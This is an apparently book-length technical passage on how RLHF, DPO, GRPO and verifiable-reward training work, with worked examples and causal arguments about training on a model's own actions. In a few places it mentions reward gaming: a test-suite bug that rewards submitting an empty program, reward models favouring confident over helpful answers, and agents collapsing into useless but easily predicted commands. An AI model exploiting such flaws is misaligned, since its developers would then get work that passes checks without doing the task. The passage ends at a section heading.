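For the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. Most of the answers came from the imitating model. Some came from policies that had already been through the third stage, since the team could repeat the last two stages with its newest policy.

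### From choices to a score

The reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training it requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired contests. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength. With the strengths written as exp(r), where r is the score,

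P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))]

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

The loss for one comparison is −log P(winner preferred to loser). It is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower. Pretraining uses the same log-loss, so the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts which of two answers a contractor would pick.

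Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

Contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in their training data, and 70% of the choices made by other contractors. On this measure, the reward models matched a typical contractor about as well as another contractor would. Their scores also reflect the contractors' oversights.

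### Making high-scoring answers more likely

The third stage needs no labels. The trainer takes a prompt, samples an answer from the current policy, obtains its score from the reward model and adjusts the policy's weights. In its simplest form the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make answer y to prompt x more probable. The first factor sets the size and sign of the step. It is the advantage, which is the score r minus a baseline b, such as the average score for that prompt. The step makes an answer more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below.

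Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 0.4, which serves as the baseline. The model stores one adjustable number for each answer, and a larger number means a higher probability. If the trainer samples B, the advantage (the score minus the baseline) is 0.6. The step raises B's probability and lowers those of both A and C, although C is the best answer, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Over many samples, the average push on each answer's number is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is −0.28 for A, +0.12 for B and +0.16 for C. C therefore receives the largest upward push, even though it is sampled only one time in ten.

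A real answer is hundreds of tokens long, and the simplest version applies the same advantage to every token, including those that contributed nothing.

The rule follows from the trajectory formula given earlier. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all trajectories τ of p(τ)R(τ). Because ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, the gradient of that sum is the average of R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ) over trajectories that the policy produces, and a trainer can estimate an average by sampling. Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum:

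log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first and last terms do not depend on the policy's weights, so their gradients are zero, and only the term for the policy's choices remains. To train a thermostat this way, the trainer doesn't have to know how a heater warms a room and needs only runs in which that thermostat operated the heater. This is why RLHF can work without an explicit causal model, and why it matters so much that the data come from the policy being trained.

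Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy, and one large step in a bad direction can ruin a model. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which addresses both problems. PPO adds a value model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, giving every token its own baseline. It also limits each step by stopping a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, since sampling.

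Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-size GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. These figures measure contractors' preferences and reflect the combined effect of all three training stages.

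The training also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by mixing in ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text, so the final InstructGPT was still trained as a predictor while it was trained as a policy.

### What the KL penalty does

In symbols, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · D(π ‖ p₀)

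Here x is an answer sampled from the policy π, and p₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model trained on demonstrations. The trainer uses the same samples to estimate the divergence. For each answer, it computes log π(x) − log p₀(x), multiplies the result by β and subtracts it from the score. An answer ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 2.3β points.

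Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a more basic reason in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, because any probability on a lower-scoring text reduces the average reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. The paper cites earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied.

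With the penalty, the best policy is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. In the example with three answers and β equal to 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, which add up to 1.98, and dividing by that total gives the probabilities in the fifth column.

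| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Best policy, no penalty | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1, the worst answer is still almost as likely as the best one, because the reference model favoured the worst answer seven to one. Halving β squares the factors, and C becomes the most likely answer. The 73% for "tea" in the earlier example comes from the same formula.

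To see why this is the optimum, subtract the penalty from each score at β = 1. C has a score of 2 and is now 3.73 times as probable as before, so it is left with 2 − log 3.73 = 0.68. B and A also come out at 0.68. When every answer is worth the same after the penalty, shifting probability from one to another gains nothing. The general proof substitutes p* into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π ‖ p*)

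The first term does not depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = p*. In the example, the maximum is 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the unchanged reference model and 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 for a policy that always answers C.

Under this formula, texts with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so the policy retains the predictor's tendencies where the reward does not distinguish between texts. A text with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the policy, however high its reward.

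The order of the two distributions in D(π ‖ p₀) also matters. Pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. The RLHF penalty instead penalises the policy for producing what the reference model would not produce. Dropping A and B altogether adds a penalty of only 2.30β, so the RLHF penalty discourages collapse but doesn't rule it out.

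### Conditioning on a good answer

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the best policy as the posterior. In their derivation, rewards are zero or negative, and exp(r) is the probability that a text counts as optimal. Subtracting 2 from each of the three scores in the example makes them all zero or negative without changing the result. The probability that an answer counts as optimal is then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C.

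If we draw 1,000 answers from the reference model and discard those that fail, about 95 of the 700 A's pass, along with 74 of the 200 B's and all 100 C's. The 268 that pass are 35% A, 27% B and 37% C, the same proportions as at β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 is the same as requiring each answer to pass two independent checks.

The penalised optimum is a predictor conditioned on success, like the simulated agent in the card game. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a sequence wins, and p₀ represents the random players, then the best policy at β = 1 is exactly that agent, which plays three diamonds a third of the time. The best policy plays three diamonds half the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. A small β makes the penalty for departing from the average player negligible.

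### What the derivation explains and leaves out

The derivation shows why the penalty is needed. Developers who want a varied, fluent model that has shifted towards good answers need a whole distribution as their target, and expected reward alone does not supply one. The derivation also separates the problem of having the wrong target distribution from the problem of failing to reach it in training. Supervised training and filtering of samples are other ways to aim at the same target.

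Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term produces degenerate models, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence term. Their second point has held up better than their first, since many recent systems train on checkable rewards without any divergence penalty and do not degenerate. A mathematics problem also has many solutions that get a reward of 1, so even a policy that maximised reward exactly could produce varied solutions.

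Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

The larger omission is that the paper takes the reward r as given. The reward enters through a likelihood, but a doctor who updates on a test result has observed something about the patient, whereas the "observation" here is a stipulation that the text is good. Its strength depends on numbers that the developers chose or learned from contractors' ratings. If contractors give high scores to confident answers, p* gives those answers more probability, whether or not the confidence is helpful.

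The formula does not describe what an action causes, because its only variables are texts and their scores. The theory determines exactly how far to move a predictor towards a given reward, but not whether that reward measures an effect of the answer.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, obtains the same target without a separate reward model or any sampling. It solves the formula for the reward:

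r(x) = β log [p*(x) / p₀(x)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs only differences. In the example at β = 1, log(0.37/0.10) is about 1.32 for C and log(0.27/0.20) is about 0.32 for B. The difference is 1, which is the gap between their scores. A policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, therefore define a reward. DPO puts that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss:

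loss = −log σ( β log [π(winner)/p₀(winner)] − β log [π(loser)/p₀(loser)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training then consists of ordinary gradient steps on a fixed set of compared pairs. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat model, used DPO, as did Tülu 3, an open model family from the same year. Lambert recommends DPO and its relatives, run on preference pairs that other models have judged, as the place where most practitioners should start.

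DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers outside the comparison data. The pairs also often come from other models, so training does not test the answers the current policy would produce. Lambert suggests this is the main reason DPO may have a lower ceiling than methods that sample from the current policy.

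Researchers have not settled how much the source of the answers in each pair matters. The Tülu 3 paper found that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used pairs in which the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. This approach relies on the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than where the answers came from.

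### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling and removes the value model. It comes from DeepSeek's 2024 project *DeepSeekMath*. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight answers, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

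Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division to remove that bias, but it may learn less from problems the model rarely solves.

The value model is typically as large as the policy. Dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each step. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) applies that limit to the whole answer instead of to each token, because a single token whose probability has changed sharply can otherwise dominate an update.

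### Rewards from automatic checks

The largest change since InstructGPT is the growth of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on tasks that a program can check. The program's score replaces the reward model and the contractors' comparisons used to train it. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) writes the objective as expected reward, without a KL term. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) likewise gives a GRPO update with rewards of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty.

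This is the objective that Korbak and colleagues warned about. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the penalty is dropped because checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A model can't easily earn a reward for a correct number by writing fluent nonsense. The lecture shows a public training run of a 7-billion-parameter model without the penalty. Over about a million answers, the reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

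Checkers do not always score answers correctly. The small search agent, with 0.8 billion parameters, learned with GRPO to use a search tool when answering general-knowledge questions. Its reward came from matching its answer against a reference text, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. The agent still scored well above its untrained score on seven benchmarks.

Many tasks have no checker. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses GRPO with scores from a rubric, a list of criteria written with experts. A rubric can rank eight imperfect answers that would all get 0 under pass-or-fail scoring. The method keeps a KL penalty, with β set to 0.1.

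This penalty is weak. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the formula for p* multiplies the reference model's odds of an answer with reward 1 over one with reward 0 by exp(10), or about 22,000. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the comparison is rough, but a policy that reached the optimum would keep little of the reference model's variety. In practice, small update steps and early stopping probably account for much of what keeps the policy close to the reference model.

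### What a 2026 recipe uses

RLHF with a learned reward model is now used for qualities that only people can judge, such as tone and helpfulness. Lambert describes the KL penalty as still the most popular safeguard in this training. DPO does a similar job with less compute, using fixed preference pairs. GRPO and related methods, used with checkable rewards, build skill at mathematics, programming and tool use. Tülu 3 was an early example of combining these approaches. It went through instruction tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, which mainly improved its conversation, and finally RLVR on about 10,000 prompts to improve mathematics and similar skills.

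The first application of the penalty to language models, in 2019, adjusted β during training. A controller raised β by up to 2% at each step when the divergence was above a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Later developers settled on a small constant. They are now removing the penalty for models that act over many turns with software tools. GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In tests on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to 0.

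Collapse remains a risk, but its usual source has changed. In long tool-using runs, according to Lambert, it comes from a gap between the model that generated the samples and the slightly different one being trained. With TMax, instability was absent in runs of fewer than five model turns and grew once runs exceeded ten. Current safeguards therefore keep the policy close to the version that produced the data, and no longer to the version it started from.

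Several developers have recently trained specialist models and then merged them. They start from a shared instruction-tuned model and train a separate specialist for each domain, mostly with reinforcement learning. These specialists then teach a single student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teachers' probabilities are used to correct it. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), an open recipe for reasoning about images and other media, trains its teachers with GSPO, starting directly from a model with 9 billion parameters. For comparison, it also trains a second set of teachers that first go through a round of supervised training.

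The final merging step optimises the penalised objective in another form. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the reward for a token as the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference model's, and shows that distillation maximises this reward with a KL penalty. When β equals 1, the reference model's probabilities cancel in the formula for p*, so the optimum is the teacher itself. This calculation uses no score from a person or a program, so it can teach the student about which answers succeed only what the teachers had already learned from their own rewards.

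## Why training on its own actions helps, and how far

Most of the methods described so far sample answers from the current model, score them and adjust the model. The model has access to everything that influenced its choices, so no hidden fact can influence both a choice and its score. If a certain kind of answer scores well in the model's own trials, then giving that answer raises the score. This training can therefore correct errors that even a perfect predictor makes when it acts, though only for the environment and reward used in training.

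### No hidden common cause

Schulte and Poupart's argument depends on a condition they call observation-equivalence, which requires the policy that produced the data and the policy being trained to base their actions on the same observations. The learner can then see every cause of the recorded actions, except random draws that affect nothing else. Once those causes are known, conditioning on an action gives the same probabilities as intervening to set it.

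In their sports example, a player is healthy half the time, is close to the goal half the time and faces an injured goalkeeper half the time. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and scores only if the goalkeeper is injured. A coach who records positions and shots but not the player's injuries sees half of the close shots go in. If the coach then orders a shot whenever the player is close, half of those shots come from an injured player, who never scores, so only a quarter go in. The player has kept track of injuries and knows that close shots go in half the time when the player is healthy and never when the player is injured. These rates stay the same when the coach orders the shot.

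Learning from one's own trials meets the condition even when the learner deliberately departs from its current policy. For example, a learner that explores by picking a random action one time in ten still bases its choices on what it sees.

A language model observes the text in its context. Its next token depends only on that text and on a random number that affects nothing else, so the token gives no information about hidden facts beyond what the text already gives. A model that plays prize-or-frog and records its own results will find a prize half the time, whichever box it opens.

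Transcripts count as the model's own experience only if they contain everything the model read when it produced them. Developers can break this condition without noticing. For example, they might train on transcripts of an assistant that could search the web, but remove the search results to save space. The model would then be learning from answers that depended on pages it cannot see. Removing a system prompt or the assistant's private reasoning has the same effect.

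Schulte and Poupart also discuss an objection from the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim. A gambler may not realise how drunk they are, and drunkenness affects which bets they choose. Intending to place a risky bet is then evidence of how drunk they are, and a reason to reconsider. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program has a defined interface, so its designers know what can influence its output. This is a strong reply for a language model during training, when the trainer has the full context and the weights.

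### What hindsight requires

Without a causal model, a learner's own experience doesn't answer questions about how a different action would have turned out, given what actually happened. Schulte and Poupart call such a question a hindsight counterfactual. Say the healthy player is close to the goal and passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been injured, so a shot would certainly have gone in, although its chance beforehand was only one half.

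The player can't get the answer from the record of past shots alone, because it only shows that such shots succeed half the time. The player also needs to know that the goalkeeper's condition stays the same from one moment to the next. This knowledge isn't needed to estimate what a shot would achieve without using the later goal as evidence.

The same question arises when a programming agent tries a repair, fails, and then finds a log entry that reveals the real fault. Standard reinforcement learning does not infer that another repair would have succeeded in that run. The agent has to try the other repair in enough runs to learn its value. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments in which an agent learned faster when a causal model filled in such imagined outcomes. Ordinary training without a causal model therefore needs more trials, but its result is not biased by the lack of one.

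### Correcting the forecast

Douglas and colleagues show how a model's own trials remove self-delusion. Write o for what the expert knew and the model does not, and s for what follows action a. A predictor trained on the expert's records learns

Q(s | a) = Σ P(s | a, o) · P(o) · π(a | o) / P(a)

where π(a | o) is the expert's policy. The last fraction reflects the expert's private knowledge. When the model acts, its choice does not depend on o, so the fraction equals 1 in the records of its own actions. A model retrained on those records learns

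Q(s | a) = Σ P(s | a, o) · P(o)

which is the formula for an intervention. Their example is a trader who buys shares before they rise and sells before they fall. The record shows a profit after every trade, so a model trained on it expects a profit whatever it does, although its own trades succeed only half the time. Retraining on its own trades brings the forecast down to one half.

The trainer doesn't need to see the hidden information, but that information must vary independently of the model's action, and the trainer must record what actually happened after it. Counterfactual teaching, the scheme of Ortega and colleagues, requires more because it needs an expert who knows the hidden information.

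However, adding the model's records to the expert's is not enough. If the data contain equal numbers of each and nothing to tell them apart, the trader's forecast would be 75%, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. Either the model's records must replace the expert's, or the data must mark who acted.

Douglas and colleagues tested this fix on their padlock game, in which experts knew five random digits of a code that the network could not know. They let the trained network play, relabelled the games in which it missed the code as failures, and trained it further on the results. The delusion measure, the divergence between the network's forecast that the lock would open and the truth, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. A network certain that the lock would open would score 1.386 if the true chance were one in four, and 0.177 if it were 84%.

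The network's forecast of its chances became more accurate, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, since the five digits were still unknown. A network trained only on random play, for the same total number of steps, opened the lock in 0.05% of games. The network learned how the game works from the expert records, and an equally long round of training on its own games corrected its forecast.

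### Retraining on successes

Predictor-policy incoherence, in which a policy chooses actions as if an average player will finish the game, takes longer to remove. Douglas and colleagues study a procedure that repeatedly replaces the policy with a version of itself conditioned on success. They prove that in a finite game with a single win-or-lose result at the end, the procedure converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability.

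When there is only one choice to make, the policy after k rounds is

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(success | a)ᵏ

Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of any action with even a slightly lower chance of success than the best one eventually shrinks toward zero, while equally good actions keep their original odds relative to each other. In longer games, the probabilities for the last move settle first. Play after the second-to-last move is then nearly fixed, so the probabilities for that move settle next, and so on back to the opening. By then, the success rates of opening moves reflect how the model itself will play the rest of the game.

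In the three-card game, where three diamonds always win and any opening heart wins half the time, the first round produces the agent described earlier, which opens with a diamond one time in three and never spoils the sequence afterwards. If that agent plays 600 games, it opens with a diamond in 200 and wins them all, and it opens with a heart in 400 and wins 200. Half of the 400 wins begin with a diamond, so the next policy opens with a diamond half the time. Because diamond openings win twice as often as heart openings, the odds of opening with a diamond double in every round.

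| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 38% |
| After 1 round | 1/3 | 67% |
| After 2 rounds | 1/2 | 75% |
| After 3 rounds | 2/3 | 83% |
| After 4 rounds | 4/5 | 90% |
| After 10 rounds | 256/257 | 99.8% |

Ten rounds of conditioning on success have the same effect as conditioning once on a much stricter criterion. The tenth policy is the same as the one obtained by using a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and the log probability of winning as the reward.

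Progress slows when actions are almost equally good. If one answer succeeds 51% of the time and another 50%, the odds of choosing the first over the second grow by 2% per round and take 35 rounds to double. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives explicit bounds on the number of rounds needed to come within a chosen distance of the optimum. An older, related method, reward-weighted regression, fits a new policy to the old policy's actions, weighting each action by the reward that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that this method also reaches the best policy. Their proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities at all, which a neural network cannot do because changing its answer in one situation also affects its answers in others.

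Limited sampling is a further difficulty, because a model that learns from its own actions gets unbiased evidence only about actions it sometimes takes. In the ten-card version of the game, after the first round of training, the model plays the diamond opening with probability one in 257. A trainer who samples 100 games has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing that opening. The retrained model would then have no evidence that it can win, and could settle on hearts and win half its games indefinitely.

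Douglas and colleagues ran two rounds of the procedure on their noughts-and-crosses network, each using 10,000 games that the network played with the success marker. When it moved first with the marker, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. Its score moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had always moved first in the extra training games.

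The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round of retraining, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it means the experiment shows better play without showing the proposed reason for it. Another prediction is that after each round, the model should play as well without the marker as the previous model played with it. It did so after the first round (0.73 against 0.71) but not after the second (0.77 against 0.82).

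### Choosing actions and wishing for luck

Conditioning on good results causes trouble when luck affects them. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.75 on average, so the certain reward is better. If the reference model chooses each half the time and β equals 1, we can apply the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to whole runs, including the outcome of the gamble.

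| Run | Original probability | exp(reward) | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reward | 0.500 | 2.72 | 32% |
| Gamble, wins | 0.125 | 20.09 | 59% |
| Gamble, loses | 0.375 | 1.00 | 9% |

The agent now gambles in 68% of the runs, and the gamble succeeds in 87% of those, because the reweighting has changed the gamble's odds as well as how often the agent chooses it. The agent can copy the 68% rate, but it would still face the true odds and earn 0.83 on average, less than the 0.875 it earned by choosing at random.

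The correct calculation holds the environment fixed. It first averages the gamble's reward over its possible outcomes, then compares exp(1) with exp(0.75). The resulting policy takes the gamble 44% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.89. It takes the gamble that often only because the penalty discourages departures from an even split.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this error to its source. The approach he reviews, control as inference, applies to each step of a run the idea that Korbak and colleagues apply to a whole text, that exp(r) is the probability of counting as optimal. It then infers which actions were probably taken if every step was optimal. Let V be the value of the situation that follows an action. Exact inference gives the action the value

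Q = r + log E[exp(V)]

in place of

Q = r + E[V]

In the example, exact inference values the gamble at 1.75 when it is worth 0.75. One excellent outcome dominates the average, however unlikely it is. Levine explains that the agent acts as if it could influence the environment as well as its own actions. He corrects this by requiring the solution to keep the environment's real probabilities, so that only the policy can change. If every action has a single possible result, the two formulas agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also attributes the optimism to exact inference and recommends the same correction.

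Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO avoid the error because they average the scores that occurred, including the unlucky ones. Methods that select or reweight finished runs can introduce the error. A trainer who keeps only the runs that earned 3 will teach the agent to gamble every time. Repetition makes this worse. In the example, the exponential weights raise the gamble's share from 68% to 82% and then 91%.

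The theorem of Douglas and colleagues avoids this problem because its outcomes are either success or failure, so the weight on an action is its true chance of success. Reward-weighted regression avoids it for a similar reason. Its weights average 0.75 for the gamble and 1 for the certain reward, so the gamble's share falls to 43%, then 36%, and eventually toward zero.

Upside-down reinforcement learning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to produce the actions that go with a requested result. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) disproved its convergence to the best policy for a wide class of environments that involve chance.

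### Leaving the tool's words out of the update

When a language model only writes text, its environment involves no luck, because each token it chooses is added to the transcript. Tools introduce luck, since a search engine may or may not return a helpful passage, and the passage becomes part of the same transcript as the model's own words.

The policy gradient relies on the environment's probabilities not depending on the model's weights. But a language model assigns a probability to every token in the transcript, including those the search engine wrote. If the trainer applies the update to the whole transcript, a successful run raises the model's probability for the helpful passage, as if the model had chosen it. This is a form of the error Levine describes, because the update shifts the network's predictions about the environment towards lucky results without making the search engine any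 more helpful.

Developers prevent this with a mask, a list that marks each token with 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if a tool did. Only tokens marked 1 are used in the update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the tool's output in the context for later steps but excludes it from the loss. Without the mask, training would also reward the model for memorising rows of the database. Verma advises building the mask piece by piece as the transcript grows and having the program stop if their lengths differ, since a faulty mask can spoil a training run unnoticed.

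Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the mask in *Search-R1*. They used PPO to train models to answer factual questions with a search engine, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly. Over seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% correct with the mask and 34.3% without it, and it did better with the mask on all seven. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without, but it did slightly worse with the mask on two of the harder sets, where it answered at most about one question in ten correctly either way.

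The experiment doesn't show why the mask helps. The unmasked update may have pushed the network towards lucky passages, or it may have added noise from a large amount of text that the model didn't write. Either would lower scores.

### Predicting the environment without rewarding it

Masking the tool's output keeps the reward from training the model's predictions of it, but the model might still gain from learning to predict that output with the ordinary log-loss, in bad runs as well as good ones. Douglas and colleagues rely on this kind of learning, because their retraining data include the lock's responses. Masked reinforcement learning trains only the model's choices, so the model might learn to act well while its predictions of what follows keep the errors they had after pretraining.

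*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two ways of preparing an agent for a computer terminal before GRPO. One trains it to predict only the expert's commands, and the other also trains it to predict the terminal's replies. Training on commands alone left the agent worse at predicting the replies than the base model. The paper suggests that this loss may partly explain why that agent also did worse after reinforcement learning.

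*ECHO* (2026) adds a prediction loss for terminal output during reinforcement learning, and the loss needs a very small weight. At a weight of 0.1, the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into running commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from learning about the environment at all. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* reports experiments that replaced the true replies in such training with replies from other situations. The resulting agents made predictions that were 15% to 62% less accurate than those of agents trained on the true replies, but they kept much of the improvement over the base model. Even random rewards increased the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. The extra training may therefore help partly by making the agent's behaviour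 more varied.

### Online and offline preference training

Training on preferences also tends to work better with fresh samples from the model (online) than with a fixed set of compared answers (offline). The causal argument does not explain this well. In the usual offline data, the learner sees the same two answers the rater chose between, so little besides the rater's own habits is left to act as a hidden common cause.

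*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that training a policy on its own samples should give the same result as training it directly on the comparisons, under the idealised conditions that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules and that optimisation is exact. When a reward model trained on the old comparisons scores the new samples, its scores add no information beyond what those comparisons contained.

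The paper then compares offline and online training in practice, on summaries of internet posts. Both arms use the same DPO loss, starting model, human comparisons and number of update steps. The offline arm trains on the human comparisons directly. The online arm first fits a reward model to them, then samples 25 summaries per post from the starting model and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. The win rate was 49.7% offline and 56.1% online for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 54.9% and 60.8% for one with 2.8 billion.

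The explanation that holds up best in the paper is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and training against it then considers only policies that are best by some simple standard. The gain comes from the reward model, and sampling is a convenient way to use it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in controlled experiments. Its offline method first trains a separate preference model, then transfers what that model has learned to the policy. It performed about as well as repeated rounds of DPO and took about 42% less training time.

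Other researchers put more weight on the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that fixed comparisons can leave a gap between the answers in the data and those the model now gives. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the difference. It proposes that offline training penalizes the wrong answers, so the policy drifts without improving. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents evidence that a better penalty does not fully explain the difference either. The best mixture of data may also change during training, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), and some developers start with other models' answers and then move to their own model's.

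Online preference training has a real advantage, but that advantage is weak evidence for the causal repair. The repair requires new information from outside the model, such as whether the lock opened or the program ran, which a reward model trained on old comparisons can't provide.

### The environment and reward of training

The corrected forecast is an average over hidden facts, weighted by how common they are in training. If a model learns prize-or-frog when each box holds the prize half the time, then plays where box 1 holds it 90% of the time, its forecast of one half will be wrong for both boxes. More training on the old games would not help. An assistant that practises on simulated customers who differ from real ones has the same problem.

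The proofs also don't cover the full setting of language models. Douglas and colleagues treat hidden facts formally only for a single step, and their theorem on repeated success applies to finite games. Their networks have at most a few million parameters. They propose testing language models next, including how RLHF and DPO affect incoherence regardless of which outputs the reward model scores highly.

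In the training environment, on-policy training estimates how an action affects the reward the trainer defined. If a bug in a test suite lets an empty program pass, on-policy training will correctly estimate that submitting one causes a reward of 1.

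## What human feedback can and cannot teach about causes

The policy step of RLHF is a sound experiment, because the policy learns from its own answers what raises the score. The reward model learns from a fixed set of human judgements rather than by experiment, so it will reward any feature of an answer that helps predict the rater's choice, whether or not that feature was the reason for the choice.

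### Longer answers and better answers

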